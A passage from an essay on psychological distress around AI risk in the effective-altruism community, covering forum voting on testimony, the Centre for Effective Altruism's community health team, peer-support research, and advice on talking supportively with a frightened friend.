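Mojave's document has another flaw that is easier to avoid. Mojave calls the sleep exercise dangerous but includes instructions for it, along with advice for readers who plan to try it anyway.

Forum votes are a poor way to judge testimony. Taylor wrote in *Occupational Infohazards* that her 2021 account of psychological harm had a score above 200 until one critical comment appeared. The post's score then fell to 61, while the comment's reached 382. Readers may have thought the post was false, incomplete, or less useful than the reply. With Taylor's agreement, LessWrong's moderators used the discussion to try out separate votes for quality and agreement, as *Experimental Two-Axis Voting* explains. Separate votes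 make the scores easier to interpret, but voting still can't establish why someone became ill.

### Somewhere to take a concern

The Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team offers a private alternative. Julia Wise, whose essays on guilt and burnout were discussed earlier, became a contact person for the movement in about 2015, and others later joined her. The team listens to people who are struggling and advises organizers of local groups. It also takes reports of harassment and other harm, so it can notice when people in different cities report the same man, and it can bar people from the Centre's conferences.

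The community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism has no power over what happens at a private party or in a shared house, and critics doubt its independence. In February 2023, *Time* magazine reported women's accounts of sexual harassment in the movement, and some of the women felt that the community had protected its own reputation. A board member of the charity that housed the Centre resigned that month over one of the incidents. Julia Wise, the team's community liaison, had known about the incident since 2021 and apologized for how she had handled it. The board member helped oversee her employer, so she had the same conflict of interest that makes complaint channels fail inside a workplace. An outside investigator should take such cases.

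The team often can't say what it knows without exposing the person who reported it, so outsiders can't tell whether it has been too lenient or too harsh. No published study measures whether communities with such a team have fewer victims.

The evidence for peer support is better, though it comes from other populations. Paul Pfeiffer and colleagues (2011) pooled seven randomized trials with 869 depressed people. Those who had peer support improved 0.59 standard deviations more than those who had only usual care, which is a moderate effect. In a few smaller trials, peer support did about as well as group cognitive behavioral therapy.

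A larger trial in Zimbabwe used trained lay health workers, many of them older women from the neighborhood. Dixon Chibanda and colleagues (2016) assigned 573 people with depression or anxiety either to structured problem-solving sessions or to improved standard care. Six months later, 14% of the first group had symptoms of depression, compared with 50% of the second. These patients' problems differed from those of programmers in Berkeley, but the trial shows that people without psychology degrees can help with training and supervision.

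Leverage's staff were also peers, and their sessions frightened people. The Zimbabwean sessions were short and addressed practical problems, and the lay workers could refer difficult cases to someone better qualified. Rethink Wellbeing, a nonprofit that grew out of effective altruism, has used a similar format, in which trained volunteers lead small online groups through CBT exercises. None of these programs treats psychosis, and a commenter on Taylor's post observed that helping someone through a mental breakdown is hard for friends and even for professionals.

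### Talking to someone who is frightened

Somebody who says "we're all going to die" may be grieving, stuck in an obsession, or thinking about suicide. A friend can find out by asking what she is afraid of, how long it has been going on, and whether she is sleeping. If there is any hint of suicide, he should ask about it directly. Tara Dazzi and colleagues (2014) reviewed 13 studies, and none found a significant increase in suicidal thoughts after people were asked, though many people fear that the question will plant the idea. If she says she is thinking about suicide, he should stay with her and help her reach a crisis line or a doctor.

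If she asks whether the danger is real, she should get a true answer. Someone who promises her that AI is harmless will lose her trust as soon as she reads the news. But much of the talk she has heard may oversimplify the evidence. Futurism's *Dark Beginnings* relays Salamon's complaint to the New York Times that people in her community discuss AI as "this all-or-nothing thing" that will either bring utopia or kill everybody.

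Research on risk communication supports using numbers rather than phrases such as "very likely", which people interpret very differently. In experiments with 5,780 people, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that giving a range around a figure reduced trust in it only slightly, while vague verbal warnings of uncertainty reduced trust more. A friend might say, "I'd guess 10% this century. People who know more than I do give figures from under 1% to over 90%, and nobody can calculate it."

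Frightening messages change behavior more when they tell people how to respond, according to a meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) covering more than 27,000 participants. They also work better for one-time actions, like getting vaccinated, than for things people must keep doing. Fear may therefore be better at getting someone to sign a petition or make a donation than at keeping her working on AI policy for ten years.

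The action doesn't have to be about AI. A nurse who hears that humanity may be in danger can write to her representative and go back to work, where her patients still need her. If she asks a friend the same question night after night, more statistics won't help. The friend can remind her that he has already answered and suggest that they make dinner.
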